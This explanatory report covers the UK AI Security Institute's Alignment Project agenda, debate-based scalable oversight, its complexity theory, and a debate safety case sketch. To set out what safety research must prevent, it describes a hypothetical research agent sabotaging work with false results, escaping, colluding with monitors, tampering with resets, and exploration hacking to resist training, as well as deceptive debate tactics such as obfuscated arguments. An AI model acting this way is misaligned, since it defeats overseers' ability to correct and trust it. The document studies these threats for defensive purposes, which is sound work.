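# The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and its research agenda for theorists

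## What the Alignment Project is and what its agenda takes for granted

The Alignment Project is a fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government's science and technology department, launched it with a coalition of partners on 30 July 2025, along with a research agenda. Much of the agenda consists of questions for complexity theorists, game theorists, information theorists and learning theorists. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, wrote that a core theme was to increase the number of theory experts working on safety, including people new to the subject (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on the Lean proof assistant's chat forum).

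### The fund and its agenda

The fund opened with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; two British public funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and UK Research and Innovation; the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; and Schmidt Sciences, the Safe AI Fund and Halcyon Futures. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private funders offered venture capital for start-ups. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* put the typical grant between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI also planned to pair each shortlisted applicant with a "research sponsor" for four weeks to help rework the proposal, and to offer grant holders support from expert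 researchers.

The fund was large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million, and reported that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment the previous year. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, at £59 million, was still much larger. The fund grew after launch. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a first-round total of over £27 million for more than 60 projects, and applications are now closed.

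AISI's alignment and control teams wrote the agenda, and Irving led the Alignment Team's research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

1. information theory and cryptography
2. computational complexity theory
3. economic theory and game theory
4. probabilistic methods
5. learning theory
6. evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
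7. cognitive science
8. interpretability
9. benchmark design and evaluation
10. methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control, meaning research on restricting and monitoring models that nobody trusts

Some areas have pages of detailed subproblems and others only a few. In the opening post of The Alignment Project, the teams caution against reading this as a ranking. They write that much of the unevenness comes from what they and their collaborators happened to have worked on, which is also why so many of the alignment questions concern debate.

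All eleven areas fall under two questions. How can people stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when the systems attempt them? How can people design systems that do not attempt such actions? This report covers the theoretical areas, where most of the work on debate addresses the second question.

### Write the argument, then look for the holes

The Alignment Team had set out its strategy two months before the launch, in a research agenda that UK AISI published in May 2025. The agenda starts from the premise that no known "technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The team also argued that the parts of alignment depend on one another in ways that are hard to see from within any one part, so researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others.

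The team's remedy begins with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For instance, a developer might argue that a chatbot cannot help anyone break into a computer network, citing its failures on a set of hacking tasks. In an alignment safety case, the system *could* cause serious harm, and the developer must argue that it will not try to.

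Nobody can write a convincing safety case today, so the team sketches one as if the research had already succeeded and marks each step that lacks evidence. It then tries to restate the missing steps as problems in established fields and pays specialists to work on them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an AI agent that does research at an AI company and might sabotage the company's research, for example by reporting false results. The sketch does not yet support a strong argument for safety, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the agenda's questions come from the sketch's premises and the gaps between them.

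The problems given to specialists can be quite narrow. One item in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concerns a proof that relies on an algorithm taking exponential time. AISI suspects that no faster algorithm would work, and asks for a proof of that or a counterexample. A complexity theorist can work on this without holding any view about AI risk. In May 2025, the Alignment Team thought that most of its open problems were separable in this way, and that the existing problems alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of theorists working on alignment.

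*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers use the borrowed term "safety case". It argues that they tend to write safety cases to justify a system after it is built, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. That seems a serious objection to treating a safety case as a licence to deploy, but it matters less for a sketch meant to identify missing research.

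Irving, who has since left AISI and cofounded the research organisation Resolution, gave his reasons for focusing on theory in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Nobody can yet run experiments on a superintelligent system, but people can model one mathematically and work out whether a given method of supervision would succeed in that model. He said that nobody can yet prove that the methods now in use would succeed, even in a toy setting.

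The team also chose to aim first at honesty, which shapes the rest of the agenda. A deceptive system can hide whatever else its developers need to know, while people can ask an honest one whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than most of what people want from an AI system. But honesty is not enough by itself, since an honest system can be wrong.

### Scalable oversight and debate

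Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods of correctly rewarding an AI system whose work people cannot efficiently judge unaided. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, and only a relevant expert can judge whether a passage is sound. Paying an expert to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive.

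One proposed method is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game in which two AI systems receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, not every consideration that bears on the choice. The hope is that when two strong players each look for the other's weakest point, the outcome of that line is good evidence about all the others. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper acknowledges that whether this holds in a given setting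 is an empirical question.

### Equilibrium and asymptotic guarantees

Debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Theorists predict how such a game will go by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-move version of the holiday debate, Alice names a place, then Bob names a place, and the judge can reliably say which of any two places is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. So in equilibrium Alice names the best destination, and the judge finds it despite only being able to compare two places at a time.

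AISI wants to extend this pattern of argument to real training. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method reaches a tolerably low rate of bad behaviour once data, training time or similar quantities are large enough. As an invented example, suppose someone proved that a model gives false answers at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the time after $n$ rounds of debate training. The bound would be 1% after ten thousand rounds and 0.1% after a million, but it would never reach zero.

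The Alignment Team chose this kind of evidence as a compromise between testing current models, which may reveal too little about much stronger ones, and full formal verification of a neural network, which may be infeasible. But a theorem about an equilibrium applies to a trained model only if training gets close to that equilibrium. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* poses research questions about this condition. The guarantee also allows 0.1% of answers to be false, or ten in ten thousand. A research project can probably tolerate ten random errors, but a capable model that could choose which ten answers to falsify would be far more dangerous at the same error rate.

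### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. For $n = 100$, a polynomial such as $n^3$ is a million, while an exponential such as $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Finding an exam timetable without clashes is a standard example. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P, and most complexity theorists believe that the three classes are different.

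Irving and colleagues used these classes to estimate what different kinds of supervision could achieve. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$.

- If $H$ must answer a question $q$ on its own, it can handle the problems in P.
- If a powerful model proposes a solution $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the question becomes whether there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. That gives NP.
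- If an opponent may reply with $y$, the question is whether some $x$ survives every reply, $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is all of PSPACE.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks for separate counts for 1–8 and 9–16. The true counts are four and two, so to reach seven she must lie about one of the halves. If she claims three for 9–16, Bob asks her to split that half, and she claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob picks 13–16, where she claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. After one more split, she must claim that 15 or 16 is prime. The judge has done some addition and now checks a single number. For numbers up to a hundred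 digits long, the same game takes about 330 splits, even though nobody could list all the primes.

The difficulty is that Bob must know the true counts to tell which half contains the lie, and for large numbers, computing them takes exponential time by the methods Irving and colleagues had in mind. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and called the result an analogy. Much of the later theory is about which results still hold when the debaters have large but limited computing power.

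### Interactive proofs and oracles

The idea of a weak party checking a strong one is older than AI debate. Shafi Goldwasser, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, introduced interactive proofs with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful prover it does not trust.

Suppose the verifier is colour-blind, and a friend, acting as the prover, claims that two balls that look identical to the verifier differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend always answers correctly. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. This shows the two properties that every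 interactive proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, is likely to convince the verifier of a false one.

In the early 1990s, Adi Shamir completed the proof that a single prover of this kind suffices for every problem in PSPACE, a result that theorists write as IP = PSPACE. Debate still uses a second debater because that proof needs a precise mathematical definition of every step of the computation. Human judgements, such as whether a competent lawyer would accept a clause, have no such definition.

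Theorists model a step like this as an oracle, a black box that answers a question without showing how it got the answer. In this literature the oracle stands for human judgement, and every query takes up somebody's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that once a computation can call an oracle, IP = PSPACE is no longer true in general. Competition between provers avoids this problem. If Alice claims that all thousand clauses of a contract are sound and Bob disagrees, Bob must name a bad clause, and the verifier asks a lawyer about that one clause instead of all thousand. The debaters also need the oracle's answers, but they predict what a person would say from what they learned in training, so only the verifier's queries take up human time.

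Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable assumptions, a verifier needs only a fixed number of queries to check any polynomial-time computation that depends on human judgement, however long the computation is. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a person, given enough time, could check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how many places in the debate transcript the judge has to look at. For any problem that debate can decide, a number proportional to $\log n$ is enough, where $n$ is the length of the input, so squaring $n$ only doubles the bound.

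## The debate-based safety case and its premises

Theorems about debate describe how ideal players would behave. A company deciding whether to run an AI agent also needs to know whether that agent behaves this way, and how much harm could follow if it does not. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues try to connect the theorems to this decision in a single argument.

### The agent in the datacentre

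Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that does AI research using a language model somewhat better than people at that work. Developers send it a question, such as how an agent that operates a computer should decide what to keep in its cache. The model works on the question in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, say twelve hours, with unrestricted use of the machines there. It then returns something like a research paper, equivalent to one or two weeks of human work, and the company resets the datacentre. Another copy of the model discusses research plans with the developers but cannot run code.

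The sketch covers only the copy in the datacentre. The copy that talks to people could mislead or even blackmail them, so it would need its own safety case. The company would also have to show that the two copies cannot secretly coordinate.

From inside the datacentre, the agent could return a false paper, hide malware in the files it sends out, or escape. Buhl and colleagues work through only the false paper, which might contain invented data or deliberately bugged code. The company trains the agent by debate to prevent this, and must then defend four claims:

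1. The agent has become good at the debate game. More precisely, training has reached an approximate equilibrium.
2. Being good at the game implies being mostly honest. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in deployment. Its error rate stays below $\varepsilon$, which is slightly larger than $\varepsilon'$.
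4. The deployment tolerates some errors. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define "honest" as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie.

The company needs all four claims to be true. If it were 90% confident in each and the claims were independent, its confidence in the whole argument would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false to simplify the presentation, but recommend that a real safety case use probabilities.

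### Has the agent learned to play well?

The sketch takes the form of a diagram in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement that someone has to defend. Evidence is something like a proof or a test result. An argument links the two, explaining why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim above it. The diagram also marks defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The branch for the agent's skill at debate looks like this, in simplified form:

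- Claim: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- Argument: this follows from three narrower claims.
  - Claim: a pair of models with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium. Evidence: a mathematical proof.
  - Claim: training has settled into a local equilibrium. Evidence: further training brings little extra reward, and the outputs look reasonable.
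  - Claim: this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Argument: this follows from three more claims.
    - Claim: training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time. Evidence: results about simpler games.
    - Claim: if training stops short, the likely reason is exploration hacking. Evidence: none yet. Defeaters: training may get stuck for other reasons, or the model may manipulate its own training.
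    - Claim: the agent is not exploration hacking. Evidence: a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to obtain.

In a local equilibrium, neither debater can gain by slightly changing how it plays, while in a global equilibrium neither can gain by any change. Suppose Bob always attacks the statistics in Alice's papers and never asks to see her code, where the errors are. Small improvements to his statistical attacks gain him nothing, so training stalls and the company sees reward level off, just as it would if Bob had no better strategy.

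The proof that suitable models exist must also make realistic assumptions about computing power. Buhl and colleagues require that one debater need only a polynomial factor more computation than the other. This is far more realistic than assuming unlimited computing power, but a polynomial factor can still be huge.

There is little evidence that training could find the equilibrium. Computer scientists can efficiently solve games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, if a table can list every possible situation, but a debate about research has too many situations to list. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a model may know things from having seen many examples, and that turning this knowledge into explicit arguments might take an enormous number of steps.

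"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" treats exploration hacking, where a model withholds its best actions so that training never reinforces them, as the main danger, but calls this judgement mostly a hunch. It sets aside the possibility that the agent manipulates its own training by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman. It describes the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking as a major gap.

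### Does playing well mean being honest?

Debate is needed because nobody can check the agent's harder answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare it with an imaginary procedure, $M$, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every line of debate. Suppose each claim splits into ten subclaims, and this happens six levels deep. The simulated judge would have to rule on a million final subclaims, which would take a person about eighty years of full-time work at ten minutes each. A debate follows only one path through these subclaims and ends with one judgement.

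Playing well then implies honesty if debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and $M$'s answers are mostly true.

To show that debate matches $M$, the company needs a proof about its particular debate protocol. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a many-step argument with at least one false step that neither debater can find. $M$ would catch the error by checking every step, but a debate might miss it. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, whose proof appeared later in 2025, would solve this problem.

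It is harder to say what evidence would show that $M$ finds the truth, because nobody can run $M$. Some truths may be hard to establish by step-by-step argument. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that a project is unpromising without being able to say why. Debate would then be unable to answer some useful questions, which is a limitation but not obviously a danger.

More worryingly, false claims might survive step-by-step argument. Suppose Alice argues that a test set is "clean". In one subclaim she uses the word to mean that the set has no duplicates, and in another that none of its questions appeared in the training data. Each subclaim may be true under its own definition, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice the switch. Some protocols let a debater cross-examine the opponent about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

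$M$ also depends on its judges. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if judges share a bias, training will reward the debaters for exploiting it. Because the judge is a model imitating people, the company has to show both that people judge well enough and that the imitation is accurate. It could test people in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are available, though good results there may not carry over to other questions. It would still have to decide how much bias is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

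The remaining premise is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims change the final answer only slightly. Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so debate reproduces $M$ with small errors, and an unstable $M$ could turn these into a wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank. They argue that instability need not make the system unsafe, because prover-estimator debate returns no answer when a question is unstable. But if most research questions are unstable, the company's agent will be safe but not very useful.

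A commenter on the forum version of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues questioned whether even the ideal procedure would find the truth in the cases that matter, or whether so large a structure of arguments would behave strangely. This seems like a real weakness, because if debate provably matches $M$, it also inherits $M$'s mistakes.

Experiments had not settled the matter by May 2025. In several studies, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text only they could read. Researchers had not found the same benefit when the debaters had little or no extra information. A superhuman researcher's advantage over its judges may lie in skill as much as in information, so these results are at least as relevant as the favourable ones. Most of the experiments used simple debates with few levels of subclaims.

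### Does the honesty last?

An agent that seemed honest in training may become dishonest in deployment, either because it meets unfamiliar situations or because it behaved well only to avoid being changed by training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training the agent during deployment. Debaters argue over each action it takes, for example whether it is the right next step for the research question, and the company updates the model after every $k$ actions, so an agent that starts to cheat faces the same training pressure as before.

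The evidence needed here is mostly about engineering. The company must show that it updates the model often enough and that every running copy receives the updates.

Continued training limits the total damage only if no single action can do much harm. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most harm one bad decision can do and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision is then at most proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

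But debate gives an imperfect reward signal, wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Buhl and colleagues add a term for this, $\rho\varepsilon' T$, which comes to $\rho\varepsilon'$ per decision and does not shrink with more training. If $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1%, this residual loss is 10p per decision when the worst decision could cost £100, but £10 million when it could cost £10 billion.

### How many bad actions does sabotage take?

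The deployment can tolerate errors only if sabotage requires many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues call the minimum number $Z$. The company must show that $Z$ is large and that the agent cannot take that many bad actions in one run.

Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is about one in ten million if sabotage takes ten, and about 63% if it takes only one. An agent with this error rate could therefore be acceptable for routine experiments, where one bad action wastes an afternoon, but not for a task where one bad action copies the model onto the internet.

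The assumption of independence matters a great deal because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% over ten runs could behave perfectly in nine of them and take ten bad actions in the tenth.

Buhl and colleagues account for part of this. They assume that the agent uses each error to do as much harm as it can, and they rely on resetting the datacentre to stop it from building up a plan over several runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might arrive at the same plan without communicating. But the agent might not need a plan that spans runs. If it could tell from the question which run mattered most, it could save its bad actions for that one, which an average error rate does not rule out.

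The company also checks the finished paper by holding $n$ separate debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false paper, five debates would let through one in 100,000 false papers. But if a paper exploits a weakness that all the judges share, it may be about as likely to pass all five debates as to pass one.

The claim can also fail if the agent becomes more capable through continued training and so needs fewer bad actions than the company estimated. It can also fail if the agent misleads people gradually, with technically true statements that no debate would mark as false.

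This part of the sketch looks the weakest, because the company must predict what a system that outperforms its own researchers could accomplish with a few actions. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument does not extend to high-stakes deployments, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. For high-stakes settings, they suggest holding debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which they expect to reduce the risk but not remove it.

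### From gaps to research questions

The table matches the main gaps in the sketch with questions from the agenda. The questions for complexity theorists and learning theorists come from UK AISI's pages on those fields, and those for game theorists come from its *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

| What is missing | Claim it would support | Field | What the agenda asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters that can play well at realistic cost | The agent plays well | Complexity theory | Protocols that work when the players have less computing power |
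| A way to recognise a merely local equilibrium | The agent plays well | Learning theory | A test for whether training has stopped at a local minimum |
| Assurance that debaters use their best moves | The agent plays well | Complexity theory and game theory | A protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, and a model of how awareness of training changes the game |
| Stability | Good play means honesty | Complexity theory | Theorems that turn unstable computations into stable ones |
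| Protection against shifting definitions | Good play means honesty | Complexity theory | A version of prover-estimator debate with counterarguments and cross-examination |
| Protection against biased judges | Good play means honesty | Complexity theory | A way for a debater to block questions that exploit human bias |
| A simulated judge that does not collude with the debaters | Good play means honesty | Game theory | Mechanisms that prevent agents from colluding with their monitors |
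| A steady error rate after deployment | Honesty lasts | Learning theory | Methods for keeping the error rate at $\varepsilon$ |
| Limits on deliberately placed errors | Errors are tolerable | Learning theory | Ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining $\varepsilon$ of cases |
| Limits on harm through technically acceptable answers | Errors are tolerable | Complexity theory | Search methods that stop a model from using its free choices for a hidden aim |

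Some of the questions are more ready for a theorist to work on than others. The questions about honesty are often precise, because there is already a theorem to improve. On deployment, UK AISI mostly asks whether any suitable method exists.

Researchers can work on these problems separately, but solving one may bring little benefit until another is solved. For instance, a guarantee against exploration hacking would show that the agent is not passing up much reward. That is reassuring only if the reward favours true answers; otherwise, better exploration may make the agent better at lying.

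Buhl and colleagues judge the argument "not strong with current techniques". In the forum version, they add that they are not confident anyone can fill the gaps. But they think better techniques could make the argument much stronger, and they suggest combining it with separate evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that the decision to deploy would not depend on debate alone.

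### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan use an aerospace example to criticize safety cases written after the fact. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and passing tests without crashing is only part of the case for its safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI researchers too often reason from the tests alone.

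They also object that much of the usual groundwork is missing. Safety engineers start by identifying hazards and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They then reduce the risks, record what remains, and make somebody responsible for accepting it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a system without making it safer.

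Some of this criticism does not apply to the debate sketch. The three include it in their survey but take their detailed examples of poor practice from other papers. They complain, for example, that another sketch attaches evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them, but the notation that Buhl and colleagues use always requires one.

The best reply is that the debate sketch is mainly about how to build the system. Its central evidence would be a theorem about the training method rather than tests of the finished agent. Buhl and colleagues say they chose this approach partly because other industries had learned that safety cases need arguments about how a system works. They also wrote the sketch before anyone had built the agent, when the design could still change. That makes the sketch much closer to the aerospace example than the criticism suggests.

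The objection about hazards and risk is harder to answer. Buhl and colleagues name three ways the agent could cause harm but analyse only one. They give no values for $\varepsilon$ or $Z$, and do not say how much risk the company should accept. Standard methods may not supply these numbers easily. Feakins, Habli and Morgan themselves note that if deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, which makes it hard to calculate risk from probability and severity in the usual way. They point instead to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

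Safety engineers could probably help most with the deployment itself. The sketch fails if staff skip a reset or if the agent switches off its own continued training, and Buhl and colleagues suggest little to prevent this beyond regular external checks. A better theorem about debate would not help with either problem, but engineers in other industries have spent decades working out how to make sure people follow safety procedures.

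## Protocols for checking a stronger system, and where they fail

Whether playing a debate well requires honesty depends on the rules. Researchers have proposed several sets since 2018, mostly because each earlier set either needed impossibly strong debaters or gave a liar a way to win.

### Debate as a quantified formula

A small formula shows why debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, as Irving and colleagues proved. Each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not":

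$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\ (x\lor y)\land(y\lor z)\land(\lnot y\lor\lnot z)$$

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. They choose values from left to right, Alice for the "there is" variables and Bob for the "for all" variable. Alice picks $x=1$, which makes the first bracket true. If Bob picks $y=0$, she picks $z=1$, and if he picks $y=1$, she picks $z=0$. Either way, the judge puts the three values into the formula and finds every bracket true. If Alice had picked $x=0$, Bob would have won by picking $y=0$, which makes the first bracket false.

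If $\exists z$ is moved in front of $\forall y$, Alice has to fix $z$ before Bob picks $y$. Bob can then always win by copying her value, which makes one of the last two brackets fail, so the new formula is false.

A formula with 300 variables has about $10^{90}$ possible settings, but the judge still checks only one. Repeated halving turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind. If Alice claims that a computation gets from one state to another in $2^n$ steps, she names the state halfway through (a "there is" move), and Bob picks the half he disputes (a "for all" move). After $n$ rounds, the judge has only a single step to check.

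The debaters need unlimited computing power because nobody knows a fast general way to find the winning moves when there are 300 variables. The theorem also assumes that the judge never gets the last step wrong and the debaters can write down each state in full.

Irving and colleagues tested a very small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two debaters with competing answers chose which ones. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters could not lie about what a pixel looked like, so the experiment left out much of what makes real debates difficult.

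### Physics debates at OpenAI

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about short, tricky physics problems. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water and melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The debaters, who included team members and contractors, understood the problems well. In each debate, one argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

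The judge did not know the physics and had to decide from the text of the debate. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. It later accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The first debates were free-form and did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made each debater split an argument into a few short claims, then continued the debate on one disputed claim.

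This led dishonest debaters to a new tactic, exploiting ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

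The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Copying a language model this way is easy because it can be run without the later messages in its context.

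Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Repeated halving works only if Alice can write down the state at the midpoint. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice about single bits of a state too large to write out, and catch her if their answers conflict. Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

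Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. Players have to be predictable to their teammates but not to their opponents, even though all four are copies of one another. If they are right that there is no equilibrium, this is a problem for any guarantee based on equilibria.

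### Obfuscated arguments

The team had fixed evasion and ambiguity, but it got stuck on the next tactic. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe a dishonest argument with these properties:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that exploring it in any simple way will probably miss the false ones.
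- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge must also be unable to tell this argument from a sound one that is just as long and fragile. A dishonest opponent can insist that the sound argument has a flaw somewhere, and the honest debater may be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found the flaw if it existed.

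For example, let $N$ be a 617-digit product of two large primes of similar size, and suppose Alice claims that $N$ is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

Alice divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt N$ into ten ranges, chosen so that the smaller factor is about equally likely to be in each, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has to dispute one, but he can only guess which is false. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten in the same way, and they repeat this until the range is small enough for the judge to check. Bob would need to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach a range that small and still contains the factor, and his chance of guessing right even six times in a row is one in a million. He almost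 certainly ends up disputing a true claim, so Alice wins.

The halving strategy depended on Bob knowing which half contained the lie, but here he knows only that there is a lie. The judge cannot fix this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there is a flaw he cannot find. Alice could then make the same claim about Bob's proof that the fast test is reliable, and defeat a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. But they also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". The first assertion is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true. She then splits each assertion in the same way, using new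 statements. After twenty rounds she has about a million claims, exactly one of which is false.

In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found they could build arguments like this for every question they had been studying. Irving, who worked on the project, told 80,000 Hours that this was one of the winning strategies. The honest debater could say that the argument was muddled and probably flawed, but the liar would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

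The honest arguments were also hard to judge. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to rule for the honest side.

This evidence consists of worked cases rather than measured win rates, and the team did not systematically check whether other experts could find the flaws. The cases do show that the problem extends beyond cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP where the checker may use randomness. In practice, the supporting arguments must be short enough for the debaters to write out in full, and much of what experts know from experience does not take that form.

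### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, works within this limit. As in the earlier contract example, Alice commits to every step and the verifier checks only the one Bob disputes. Alice cannot hide a flaw in parts she has not written yet, and Bob can find any error by checking the steps one at a time.

Suppose a computation takes $T$ steps, some of which consist of asking a person a question of length $l$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that there is a debate protocol with cross-examination where:

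- the honest debater needs $O(T\log T)$ time, not much more than it takes to do the computation;
- the verifier needs $O(l\log T)$ time;
- the verifier asks people a fixed number of questions, however large $T$ is;
- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the verifier can do their part in a realistic amount of time. Recursive debate loses this property when a debater uses obfuscated arguments.

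*Debate is efficient with your time* applies the same technique to circuits, which compute an answer through a network of simple gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads $\log_2 s$ bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper also shows that it would be very hard to prove that judges must sometimes read much more. Proving that the judge must read at least $\log_2 n+6$ bits for some problem in P would imply that any circuit for that problem needs at least $8n$ gates. The best proven bound for an explicit problem is about $5n$, so this would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. These results again assume all-powerful debaters.

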